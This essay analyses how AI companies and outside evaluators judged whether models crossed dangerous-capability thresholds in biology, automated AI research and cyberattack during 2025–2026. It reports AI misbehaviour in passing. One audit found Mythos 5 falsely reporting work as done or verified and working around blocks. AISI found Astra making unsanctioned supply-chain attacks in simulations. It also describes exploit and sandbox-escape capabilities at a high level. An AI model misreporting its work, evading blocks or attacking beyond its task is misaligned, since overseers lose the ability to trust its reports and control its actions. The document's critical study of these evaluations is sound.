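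The pattern has exceptions. The 421 forecasters in Epoch AI's study predicted several test scores accurately and overestimated one. They also badly underestimated AI companies' revenue, which depends on usefulness outside tests. The clearest cases of experts overrating AI come from two trials of models from the first eight months of 2025. In METR's original trial, AI slowed developers down, but within about a year it was probably speeding those same developers up. An expert who discounts today's models because of those trials may therefore be underrating them.

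The gap between a model's test score and its real effect should also differ between thresholds. In biology, a person or a robot still has to carry out what the model describes, and the Active Site trial showed how much can go wrong at that stage. A cyberattack takes place entirely on computers, as does much of AI research, so success in a realistic test is stronger evidence of a real effect. Experts who assume that the gap is as large in those fields as in biology are more likely to recognise a crossing late.

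## Company decisions on biological weapons and automated AI research

An AI company has to judge a new model before releasing it, while forecasters can wait to learn whether they were right. Anthropic's decisions between May 2025 and November 2026 are the easiest to follow because the company explains its judgments in system cards, the long technical reports it publishes with its major models. In most of these decisions, Anthropic applied a threshold it had written itself.

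### Safeguards without a finding

In May 2025 Anthropic released the models Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. At the time, its policy sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels. A model that reached the lower threshold for biological and similar weapons needed the third level, which included tighter security against model theft and filters that block dangerous questions about biology.

In its *System Card* (2025) for the two models, Anthropic said it was applying the third level to Opus 4 without having decided whether the model had crossed that threshold. Opus 4 had done better than earlier models on virology tasks, and several outside testers reported that its performance was qualitatively different from that of any model they had tested before. Anthropic could not clearly rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, so it called the safeguards "a precautionary, provisional action". It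 ruled out the need for the fourth level and kept Sonnet 4, which had improved less, at the second.

The decision resembles applying the lower bar in the cascade arithmetic, where experts say yes at 20% instead of 50%, although Anthropic did not state a probability. The same people had tested both models, and Anthropic treated Sonnet 4 differently, which suggests that the "cannot rule out" standard could still distinguish between them.

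OpenAI made a similar decision two months later. In July 2025 it released ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web and operate a computer, and treated it as High in biology. OpenAI defined High as the ability to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and it acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that the system could do this.

OpenAI was probably not just copying Anthropic. It had warned in February 2025 that its models were close to this level, and in June it said it expected coming models to reach it. But the two companies were partly looking at the same evidence. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, the major developers share the virology test through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

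The safeguards may also have come before the models had the dangerous capability. The novice trial that summer found no significant benefit from models of that generation, though it was too small to rule one out.

### A question that stayed open

In 2026 Anthropic adopted two new labels, CB-1 for the threshold on known chemical and biological weapons and CB-2 for the threshold on new ones. In April it found it hard to be confident about whether Mythos Preview had crossed CB-1. In June it said it was treating Mythos 5 as having CB-1 abilities, and in September it described that treatment as conservative. By then, sixteen months after the Opus 4 decision, it had still made no firm finding on whether its models had crossed CB-1.

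A formal determination would have changed little, because the safeguards were already in place, and Anthropic's process allows a shorter analysis in such cases. By June, Anthropic had also reversed the burden of proof. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 explains that the company would class the model as CB-1 unless it saw compelling evidence to the contrary. This is a sensible way to run a safety programme, but it leaves no date on which Anthropic recognised the crossing, so nobody can measure how late that recognition came.

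Anthropic also changed what it counted as a warning in a trial where biologists with PhDs used a model to write a laboratory protocol for a difficult virus. Graders checked each protocol for 18 errors, any of which would make it fail. Anthropic had treated an average below 4.5 errors as an important signal. In February 2026, after consulting experts, it lowered that threshold to 1.8 because it thought the new figure better reflected the problems people meet when they turn a protocol into laboratory work. The group using Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 errors, so the change made no difference to that model.

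The new mark did make a difference for the next model, Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports an average of 4.3 fatal errors, which would have been a signal under the old mark but was not under the new one. Anthropic had also reclassified the trial. In February it was listed among the tests for the higher level of biological danger, and by April it was listed as a test for known weapons. Both changes have reasonable grounds, since a protocol with four fatal errors doesn't work, and the virus and the method were already in the literature. Anthropic applied the CB-1 safeguards to Mythos Preview anyway. But both changes also made a warning about the higher threshold less likely, and Anthropic made them just before a result that would otherwise have triggered one.

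### From "significantly help" to "functionally substitute"

Anthropic later changed the CB-2 threshold itself. In April 2026, a model reached CB-2 if it could "significantly help" threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing, to make and use weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. Anthropic conceded that on a very literal reading Mythos Preview and many other models already did so, because they made such people more productive in general. It argued that the risk it had in mind was a step change, of the kind a team would get from constant access to a world-leading expert. It also thought that a looser reading would make CB-2 mean the same as CB-1, and said it would probably revise the wording.

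Anthropic tested Mythos Preview against its intended meaning of the CB-2 threshold. More than a dozen specialists worked with the model and rated its help from 0 to 4, where 3 meant the help of a knowledgeable specialist and 4 meant the rare insight of a world leader in the field. Anthropic would have treated the ratings as a meaningful sign of CB-2 if at least a third of the specialists, and no fewer than three, had given a 4. The median rating was 2, and nobody gave a 4.

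In May, Anthropic rewrote the threshold. A model now reaches CB-2 if it can "functionally substitute" for the scarce human expertise that is the main barrier to developing new weapons. In June, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not reached CB-2, but called the judgment "much less clear and obvious" than before. In the same document, it wrote that without safeguards the model could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It thought the model could probably speed up expert teams developing new biological weapons and materially raise their chances of success.

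The critics' objection is strongest here. Anthropic had wanted to rule out a reading in which general productivity gains would count, but a model that materially raises a team's chances does more than make its members generally productive. Anthropic would have struggled to deny that Mythos 5 was over the threshold under the April wording, but could deny it weeks after the rewording. A developer that can change a threshold as its models approach it will rarely have to admit that a model has crossed it.

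In Anthropic's defence, it had announced the likely change in April, explained what it would measure, and pointed to similar language in an older version of its policy. It also strengthened its safeguards without a finding that the model had crossed the threshold. It released the model to the public as Fable 5, with filters that pass questions about advanced biology to an older model, and reserved the unfiltered biological abilities for vetted users. But it kept its security at the existing level, while conceding that a sophisticated state making a determined attempt could have a significant chance of accessing the model without its safeguards. The new wording is probably better than the old, but outsiders can't tell from its timing whether Anthropic was clarifying the threshold or retreating from it.

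The evidence on Mythos 5 was mixed enough for reasonable people to disagree. The strongest evidence that it had crossed the threshold came from an exercise on protecting crops from an imagined disease. Six biologists, three of them specialists in plant disease, each worked for 16 hours with an expert in using AI. Two of the non-specialist teams produced plans that beat those of all three specialist teams on quality and feasibility. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

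With only six teams, the result could easily have been chance. If all the teams had been equally good, non-specialist teams would have taken the top two places 20% of the time (3/6 × 2/5). Equal performance would still mean the model had removed the specialists' advantage, but no teams worked without AI, so nobody measured how large that advantage normally is. When Anthropic repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1 and five teams, the specialists did slightly better, though the graders could not reliably tell which teams were specialists.

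Anthropic cited the model's weakness at open-ended invention and its poor strategic judgment as evidence that it had not crossed the threshold. The model extended whatever plan a user proposed, sometimes after identifying a flaw in it. Anthropic also expected models to do worse in real work than on tests, as it had seen happen in software. Anthropic could not test in a laboratory whether the model's designs would work.

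Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, again found no crossing of the CB-2 threshold, citing much the same weaknesses. The human ratings varied widely, with two chemists rating the model as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist and a third giving it 0. The experts had mostly used an earlier version without safety training, which may have shown the weaknesses more strongly than the released model. Anthropic said this modestly reduced its confidence.

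### A survey of sixteen people

At the start of February 2026, Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Later that month, the company adopted its current tests, which are whether an AI system could replace its whole research staff or double the rate of progress.

Opus 4.6 passed most of Anthropic's rule-out tests for this threshold. It scored 0.61 on one set, where the pass mark was 0.6. Another task was to make a piece of code run faster. Anthropic estimated that an expert would need about 40 hours to achieve a 300-fold speedup. Opus 4.6 achieved a 190-fold speedup with the standard tools and a 427-fold speedup with an experimental set. Better tools could therefore more than double the model's performance, which made it hard to say how far below the threshold it was.

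Because its tests were saturated, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. Anthropic asked them whether the model was more than 50% likely to become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do the job. Earlier surveys had focused on the heaviest users, whose work may be unusually easy to automate, so Anthropic deliberately included other staff in this one. It noted, however, that people who use a model less may also know less about what it can do.

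Anthropic then contacted the five who had not answered "unlikely". Some of their answers seemed inconsistent, because they also doubted that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic reported that all five had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection. It gave the final result as none out of 16 and concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold. But it called the case for this conclusion weaker than for any earlier model, placed Opus 4.6 in a "gray zone", and thought it highly likely that models could cross the threshold in the near future.

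### What METR found

Anthropic used the same survey in its first Risk Report, published that February. For its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), finished in April, METR examined the survey's questions and Anthropic's summaries of the follow-up conversations. METR rated a problem as minor if it was very unlikely to change the report's conclusion, significant if it added real uncertainty, and critical if it would probably have changed the conclusion.

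| METR's objection | Rating |
|---|---|
| The lowest answer available was "unlikely", meaning under 50% | Significant |
| Staff may misjudge how AI affects their own work | Significant |
| AI could greatly speed up research without fully automating it | Significant |
| Anthropic gave no explicit argument that AI research would give early warning of danger in other fields | Significant |
| The title and wording may have nudged staff towards ruling the threshold out | Minor |
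| Anthropic questioned only the staff whose answers implied more danger | Minor |
| Only 16 people answered | Minor |

The first objection to the survey is the most serious. Anthropic would have reported the same result whether all 16 respondents thought there was a 40% chance that the model could soon replace a researcher or a 1% chance, because they would have chosen the lowest answer in both cases. This is the same problem as with the three experts who each thought a crossing was 43% likely and answered "probably not". METR suggested adding an option such as "under 1%" or letting people write any percentage.

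The survey's title included the name of the threshold, and staff read in the opening that the survey was one of the main inputs for ruling the threshold out or in. The crucial question was in a table labelled as covering abilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months. METR thought it was acceptable to state the survey's purpose, but that the wording might lead people to understate what the model could do.

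METR also thought employees might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in conversation than on a form. It had no reason to think this happened, though it had seen only summaries. Even without pressure, questioning only one side can distort a result. Suppose two of the 11 who answered "unlikely" had also misread the question and would have changed to "likely" after a conversation. Nobody asked them, so the final count of "likely" answers was zero when it should have been two.

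The count of zero was also slightly wrong. Anthropic told METR that one of the five had never directly answered the question and "was clearly answering something different". METR proposed a more accurate summary, in which 15 people put the chance below 50% and one had not answered. It treated this as a significant issue in its first version but removed it from the second, expecting Anthropic to correct the report. A sample of 16 could also miss a sizeable minority. If 17% of all the technical staff had thought the model could soon do the job, a random sample of 16 would have included none of them about one time in 20.

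METR's point about partial automation applies to the argument more than to the survey. AI could make progress much faster without replacing researchers, for example if it wrote all the code, ran all the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction. Showing that the model could not do an entry-level researcher's whole job therefore did not rule out the danger.

Despite all this, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in the report. Anthropic had privately given METR more information about how staff used the model and the mistakes the model made, which helped but was not enough. METR was convinced by its own testing, together with months of public use in which nobody had credibly reported the model automating a dangerous field of research.

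METR therefore reached Anthropic's conclusion using partly separate evidence, which makes the conclusion more credible. But the months of public use came after Anthropic's decision in February, so they could not have justified it. Public use is also reassuring only if the model turns out to be safe. If Opus 4.6 had been over the threshold, this might have become clear through people using the dangerous capability during those months.

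### From a survey to a trend line

Anthropic surveyed 18 staff about Mythos Preview. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months' work on its tools. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the answers with those five people, as had happened before, but this time it did not follow up with them.

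Before any follow-up, 5 of 16 people (31%) had given worrying answers about Opus 4.6, and 5 of 18 (28%) did so for Mythos Preview, a far more capable model. The staff may have raised their standard for what the job requires, or the surveys may have been too small and too loosely worded to detect the difference. Either way, the answers are weak evidence of how close a model is to the threshold.

The survey was no longer the main evidence. The Responsible Scaling Officer talked to staff, watched them work, and judged that the model was not close to replacing them. Anthropic admitted that the basis for this judgment was hard to explain to outsiders. It also had to explain why its combined score for many tests had recently been rising between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where analysts placed the change. A doubling in speed caused by AI would have met the new threshold.

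Anthropic concluded that AI had not caused the jump. The researchers behind the main advances said they had made them without much help from AI. Any help would have come from earlier models, so the jump was not evidence of what Mythos Preview could do. Some employees had credited the new model with major research contributions, but these looked smaller when Anthropic checked them. Anthropic acknowledged some selection bias in this check, because it had concentrated on the positive claims. In the February survey, too, it had checked mainly the reports that pointed to danger.

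The last reason was that the estimated productivity gain was too small. Staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. Anthropic calculated that the gain would have to be roughly ten times larger, or about 40-fold, to double the rate of progress, because progress also depends on computing power. If progress grows as a power of productivity, this implies an exponent of about 0.19, and a fourfold gain speeds progress up by about 30%. If the exponent were 0.5, a fourfold gain would be enough to double the rate. This part of the finding therefore depends on how strongly progress responds to productivity, which Anthropic estimated without giving the value. Staff may also have overestimated their gains, as the developers in METR's first trial did, which would make a crossing less likely.

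In June, Anthropic relied on daily use and on the trend to assess Mythos 5. It searched a sample of 886 uses by its staff and found 41 in which the model stated an unchecked guess as fact, 16 in which it wrongly reported work as done or verified, and nine in which it worked around a block instead of stopping. In one case the model reported that a software release was healthy after checking for only one type of error. These examples are persuasive evidence that the model was unreliable, but Anthropic did not report how often its human researchers make comparable mistakes, so the counts don't show how far the model was from replacing them.

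The trend evidence was that Mythos 5 stood about as far above the earlier trend line as Mythos Preview had. Anthropic reasoned that if AI had been speeding up its own development, each new model should have pulled further ahead of the line, so the earlier jump looked like a single event. The reasoning is sound, but the measurements are rough. Mythos 5 scored 161.3 and Mythos Preview 158.9, with overlapping margins of error. When Anthropic recalculated the scores for its September report, Mythos 5 fell 1.8 points to 159.5, a drop equal to three-quarters of its original lead over Mythos Preview.

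METR tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. It could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities, but thought the model probably could not automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It considered the advance roughly on trend, partly because of further information from Anthropic. Anthropic then cited METR's view as consistent with its own, but the two judgments are not fully independent because both rely on some of the same evidence from Anthropic.

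In September, Anthropic found on the same two grounds that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed the threshold. Anthropic was less confident than in earlier reports, because its most concrete tests had saturated and it was seeing early signs of possible acceleration. It also said that its indicators lag, so it would have difficulty measuring a very recent speed-up. METR saw an above-trend gain on one task relevant to AI research but suspected that this was not enough for drastic acceleration. METR said it had not set out to verify whether the model met any particular threshold.

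In November, the month it released Mythos 5.2, Anthropic made the declaration described earlier, basing it on expected progress rather than on its newest released model. METR thought it plausible that the company's mid-July models had already crossed the threshold. If the evidence available in July would have justified that conclusion, Anthropic was about four months late. But a judgment of plausibility is a weak basis for choosing that date, and the released models don't fully show what the company had, since its August Risk Report also covered two models it did not plan to release.

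### OpenAI's later trigger

OpenAI's framework of April 2025 has a similar category, called AI self-improvement. A model reaches High if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches Critical if it is a superhuman research scientist or if it meets the test described earlier, five times the 2024 rate of progress for several months. OpenAI calls the first a leading indicator and the second a lagging one.

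Critics object that the second trigger comes too late. OpenAI gives one generation every four weeks as an example of the required pace. If "several months" means three, OpenAI would have built about three new generations, or 15 months of progress at the 2024 rate, before the evidence was complete. Its safeguards would have been designed for weaker models that were by then well out of date. Anthropic's threshold requires only a doubling of the pace of progress, and it also counts progress that the company expects.

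Waiting does protect against false alarms. Anthropic's scores jumped with Mythos Preview and then went back to growing at roughly their old rate, and a rule that reacted to a single jump might have triggered in April. OpenAI's leading indicator could also trigger sooner than its lagging one. But deciding whether a model is a superhuman research scientist takes the same kind of expert judgment that Anthropic's staff surveys failed to provide, so in practice OpenAI might have to wait for the months of data.

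### Herding or a vague question

The five employees who changed or abandoned their answers in February 2026 are the clearest case of people moving towards a majority. Much of this change was probably clarification, because the question combined several uncertain things: what an entry-level researcher does, how much tool-building to allow for, and what probability counts as "likely". Some of the five had also contradicted themselves on the form before anyone spoke to them.

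But Anthropic gave two explanations for the changes. One was that some respondents had pictured the wrong threshold, so they were correcting a misunderstanding. The other was that some became "more pessimistic upon reflection" about the model, which means they changed their minds about the facts after talking with a colleague, apparently without new evidence. They may have thought more carefully, or they may have deferred to the colleague. The direction of the changes doesn't show which, because the five had given the highest answers and could only move down.

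Anthropic could have told the two explanations apart by rewording the question and sending it to all 16 people again, anonymously. If the wording had been the problem, some of the 11 who answered "unlikely" might have changed their answers too. Anthropic had another chance with Mythos Preview, but it did not follow up on the five worrying answers and instead guessed how a conversation would have changed them.

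The staff showed little sign of a cascade, since they at first answered a form instead of speaking in turn. Layering, in which the verdict on one model rests on the verdict on the last, was a greater risk. Anthropic knows of this risk. In February it declined to rely on one set of biology questions because gradual gains can hide the crossing of a threshold, and it assessed Mythos 5 directly on AI research instead of relying on its verdict for an earlier model. But when it cleared Mythos 5.1 on new biological weapons, much of its case was that the model was only modestly better than Mythos 5, which it had already placed near the threshold.

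## How experts settled disputes over cyberattack, cryptography and mathematics in 2026

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that it did not plan to release its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public, because of what the model could do in a cyberattack. The company had spent several weeks using the model to search widely used software for security flaws. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it.

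Anthropic gave the model to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, with up to $100 million of free use, so that they could repair flaws before attackers had a similar tool. Some forecasters treated the decision to withhold the model as evidence in itself. Other outsiders could check very little, because many of the flaws had not been repaired and describing them would have helped attackers. For these unrepaired flaws, Anthropic published hashes, short codes computed from a text. Once Anthropic releases the text, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that the text existed in April. Until then, outsiders cannot tell from a hash whether a flaw is serious or real.

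### The first ten days

The first detailed challenge came within two days from AISLE, a company that runs its own AI system for finding flaws. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort describes giving eight small, cheap models the code that contained Mythos Preview's best-known find, a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. All eight spotted it, but only one fully worked out the subtler OpenBSD flaw.

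A reader then gave one of the small models the repaired version of the FreeBSD code, and it still reported a flaw. Fort responded by running six models three times each on both versions. They flagged the flawed code all 18 times, but also flagged the repaired code 12 times out of 18. At those rates, a warning multiplies the odds of a real flaw by only 1 ÷ (12/18), or 1.5. In a program with 10,000 functions, ten of them flawed, the models would flag all ten along with about 6,660 sound ones. The true rate of false alarms is probably lower, because the repaired code closely resembles the flawed code and Fort's instructions encouraged the models to look for problems.

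The small models also had an easier job than Mythos Preview, because Fort had shown them where to look. He acknowledged that his tests did not show such models could find and attack flaws on their own, and he thought Mythos Preview stood apart in the most inventive part of building an attack. AISLE's *System Over Model* later addressed the first problem with a program that runs small models across a whole codebase, without showing them where to look. The program repeatedly found the same FreeBSD flaw, but AISLE already knew about that one, so the new flaws it found that FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed are better evidence.

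Schneier, a veteran writer on computer security, called the launch "very much a PR play" in *On Anthropic’s Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing* on 13 April. But he also accepted that the new models could write working exploits without human help. He thought defenders had an advantage for now, because an AI system can find and help fix a flaw more easily than it can find and exploit one.

Four days later, in *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2026), Schneier and David Lie complained that Anthropic had shown the public only selected successes. For example, Anthropic had reported that Mythos Preview produced 181 working attacks from a set of flaws in the Firefox browser, where the company's previous best model had managed two. It had also reported that security contractors agreed with 89% of the model's severity ratings. But it had not reported how often the model raised false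 alarms, so outsiders could not judge how much skilled human work the model still required.

### One experiment, counted several times

The computer scientist and author Cal Newport looked for independent opinions and found several sceptics. Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, cited four of them:

- Philo Groves, who pointed out that the attack on Firefox needed some common security features to be switched off
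- the chief executive of Hugging Face, who reported that small models had recovered much of the same analysis
- Fort, who had found that eight existing models could spot the FreeBSD flaw
- Schneier, who had written that nobody needed Mythos to find these flaws

A reader commented that the chief executive was describing Fort's experiment. Schneier had relied on it too, so three of the four opinions came from one study, and treating them as independent is the double counting that Eyster and Rabin modelled. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* lists other experts and commentators who quoted the experiment, including Davi Ottenheimer, Rock Lambros and Gary Marcus.

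People who believed Anthropic made the same mistake. Schneier complained that reporters were repeating the company's talking points without examining them. A reader who saw ten such articles had still seen only Anthropic's account. In mid-April, much of the public argument rested on Anthropic's selected successes and AISLE's experiment, and both companies had products to promote.

### The British tests

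The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, had been testing models' cyber abilities since 2023 and had its own access to Mythos Preview. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports two kinds of test. In the first, a model has to break into a small target and retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, none of which any model had completed before April 2025.

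The second kind tests whether a model can combine these skills. AISI built a simulated company network and a 32-step attack on it, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. It estimated that the attack would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed a second simulation, of an industrial control system.

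AISI's simulated networks had no defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. The result showed that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once someone had given it access, but AISI could not say how it would do against well-defended ones.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon reached about the same level. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that it succeeded on 71.4% of the expert tasks, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview. The Mythos Preview figure is slightly lower than the one AISI first published. GPT-5.5 also completed the 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts. Some sceptics concluded that Mythos Preview was nothing special, since OpenAI had launched an equally capable model and no catastrophe had followed.

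In May, AISI published results for a newer version of Mythos Preview. It completed the 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial one in 3 of 10, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. With so few attempts, even if the two versions had been equally good, the newer one would have led by at least three successes about 18% of the time on the first simulation and 11% on the second. It would have done so on both only about 2% of the time, so the newer version was probably better.

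AISI also had to revise its own November 2025 estimate that the length of cyber task a model could complete was doubling every eight months. By February it had shortened the doubling time to 4.7 months, and both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above the faster trend. Even so, Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quotes AISI as saying that its evidence did not show when AI would reach particular capability thresholds.

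### One flaw in curl

The best-known sceptical result about Mythos Preview came from curl, a program that transfers data over the internet and runs in billions of phones, cars and televisions. Curl's developers had good reason to want the model to succeed. The lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, accepted an offer of access, waited for weeks, and eventually let someone else run the model on curl's code and send him a report.

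The report arrived on 6 May and listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in curl. Stenberg (2026), in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, explains that his team spent hours reviewing them and accepted only one as a vulnerability, of low severity. Of the other four, three were false alarms and one was an ordinary bug. He concluded that the excitement about the model had been "primarily marketing", though he said it might do better on other software.

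Other AI tools had searched curl's code over the previous eight to ten months and prompted between 200 and 300 repairs. Mythos Preview was therefore looking for flaws those tools had missed, so the number it found was not directly comparable with theirs, and Stenberg allowed for this. The report also described about 20 lesser bugs with hardly any false alarms, which is useful evidence on the question Schneier and Lie had raised.

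In October Stenberg announced that the next release of curl would repair 22 more vulnerabilities, including one that was only the third since 2021 that the project had rated high. He did not say who or what had found them. Unless programmers introduced most of these flaws after May, the Mythos Preview scan had missed many of them. That supports his doubts about that scan, but it also shows that one scan by any tool can establish little about what flaws remain.

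### Why informed people had disagreed

On 11 June Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and found three sources of confusion. One was that people had been talking about different versions of Mythos Preview. Anthropic had an early version and a much stronger one, which its partners received in April. Some of the published tests used the early version, whose cyber abilities were very close to those of GPT-5.5, so people who called the two models equal were right about the version they had seen.

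Many of the tests in these comparisons were also nearly saturated. Newport had pointed to CyberGym, a test on known software flaws, where Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and Opus 4.6 scored 66.6%. He called this solid incremental progress, although the failure rate had roughly halved. Epoch AI later used a corrected score of 74% for Opus 4.6, which makes the gain smaller. But Epoch AI also thought the best models had practically reached the test's ceiling, so CyberGym could not have shown a large jump in ability.

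The third confusion was between finding flaws and exploiting them. Epoch AI combined about 15 tests, most of which measured exploitation, into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. The April version of Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% range 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). The ranges overlap, but newer, unsaturated tests also showed a wide gap between the two models.

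The evidence on finding flaws was much less clear. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws on public record was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic was paying for a great deal of searching in those months, so the rise may partly reflect more searching, the same problem faced by the analysts who counted trucks in Iraq. Older models might have found many of the same flaws if somebody had spent as much money running them.

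The security company XBOW came closer to a fair comparison by running several models on the same tasks. The Decoder reports that Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer flaws than Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview found about 11 flaws for each one it missed and GPT-5.5 found about 7.5, so their success rates were close, at about 92% and 88%. XBOW also found that giving GPT-5.5 more time often produced equal or better results for less money.

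Three doubts therefore remained after the spring. Nobody had shown that Mythos Preview found many more flaws than other models for the same money, and no outsider had shown that it could defeat active defenders. Much of the evidence was also still held by Anthropic and its partners, who had received free use of the model. By 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) had reported more than 10,000 serious flaws. Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, objected that almost none of them had been patched and that the company was asking people to trust it about the details. He also wrote that it was "just not true" that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. That goes too far, given XBOW's results and Epoch AI's view that Mythos Preview raised fewer false alarms and judged severity better, but it is defensible if the models are compared on the same budget.

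Experts changed their minds less between April and June than the headlines suggest. Schneier had accepted within a week that the new models were better at writing exploits, and Fort had conceded much the same. By June, outsiders could also estimate how large the advance was. Anthropic had caused some of the dispute by leading its announcement with the thousands of flaws the model had found. Its researchers did not explain until 22 May, in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), that the model's ability to turn flaws into complete attacks had worried them most.

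If the evidence Anthropic held privately is counted, there was probably enough by 7 April to settle the question of AI's ability to exploit flaws. On that basis, experts took six days to agree if Schneier's first post marks the agreement, or about nine weeks if Epoch AI's review does. By June, they had not agreed about AI's ability to find flaws, and there was not yet enough evidence to settle that question.

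### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

The dispute over Mythos Preview was about how large an advance it was, because Anthropic's policy had no threshold for cyberattack. OpenAI's policy had one, so in August OpenAI had to make a formal determination about its model Astra. Under that policy, a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions. The first, described earlier, concerns finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many hardened systems. The second requires the model to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

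On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that its staff had concluded the night before that they could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. The company paused any work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. On 1 September, it announced that Astra met the threshold, the first of its models to do so. It released the model two days later as GPT-6 Astra, at first reserving the most advanced cyber abilities for a small group of testers.

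OpenAI took 25 days to get from "cannot rule out" to a firm finding, while Anthropic left its question about known biological weapons open for 16 months. This is partly because a company can let a model attack real software in an isolated laboratory and see whether it gets in, but it cannot let a novice build and release a pathogen.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company had retired its older cyberattack tests because they were saturated. A newer test, ExploitBench, was no longer much help either, because Astra scored 100% even at the lowest effort OpenAI tried and may have seen some of the answers in training. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it was given and instead used a different published flaw that it recalled. OpenAI therefore assembled 20 serious flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better on these than the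 company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws in the process.

The most direct evidence came from tests on real products. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, the software and ordinary research tools, and let it run up to 64 helper agents. They monitored safety and checked the results, but could not offer ideas or steer the work. Astra broke out of a widely used browser after 29 hours. The experts then noticed that this copy lacked some of the protections in the official release, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack to that release. It succeeded after another 12 hours. Astra also took control of a well-protected operating system within 12 hours, starting from an ordinary user's account.

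The missing protections are similar to the problem Groves raised about Mythos Preview and Firefox. In April, outsiders had to argue about how much such a difference mattered, whereas OpenAI's experts could find out by rerunning the test on the harder target.

### Whether outside experts agreed

The company Irregular tested Astra in cooperation with OpenAI. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes 226 challenges on real software and devices, with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. On hard challenges, the success rate was 39% for Astra and 17% for Sol. Irregular concluded that attackers using Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but it saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Neither model solved any of the seven challenges in the highest category, Elite.

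That appears to conflict with OpenAI's definition, because both conditions concern hardened systems. The two sets of results may still be compatible. OpenAI's experts and Irregular may mean slightly different things by "hardened", and OpenAI let Astra work for up to 41 hours on one browser. Seven challenges are also a small sample. A model that could solve 35% of such challenges would still fail all seven about one time in 20.

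The word "many" is a bigger difficulty. OpenAI described complete successes against one hardened browser and one hardened operating system. Irregular also reported flaws in a common database, a phone and part of another browser, though it had switched off that browser's main containment. This is strong evidence that Astra could do what the threshold describes at least twice, but OpenAI had to generalise from those cases to "many". The inference is reasonable, since the model had no special help with either target, but a strict reader could have waited for more examples.

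Irregular did not say whether Astra had reached the Critical level. AISI's post of 28 September found that in simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on the software supply chain more often than earlier OpenAI models. AISI was testing how the model tended to behave, not whether it met OpenAI's definition of Critical. The outside evidence therefore supported a large advance, but only OpenAI had judged whether Astra met the definition.

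The company's admission is more credible because the finding meant delays and restrictions. But the company also stood to gain, since it was presenting Astra as the most capable model it had ever broadly released. The admission is also weaker evidence because it did the company less harm, as the safeguards were already prepared and the model was released two days later.

### A proof that a computer could check

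Mathematicians took a day to confirm a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the proof on 20 November. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reports that he found it with the company's AI, Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified it as correct on 21 November, after several independent checks.

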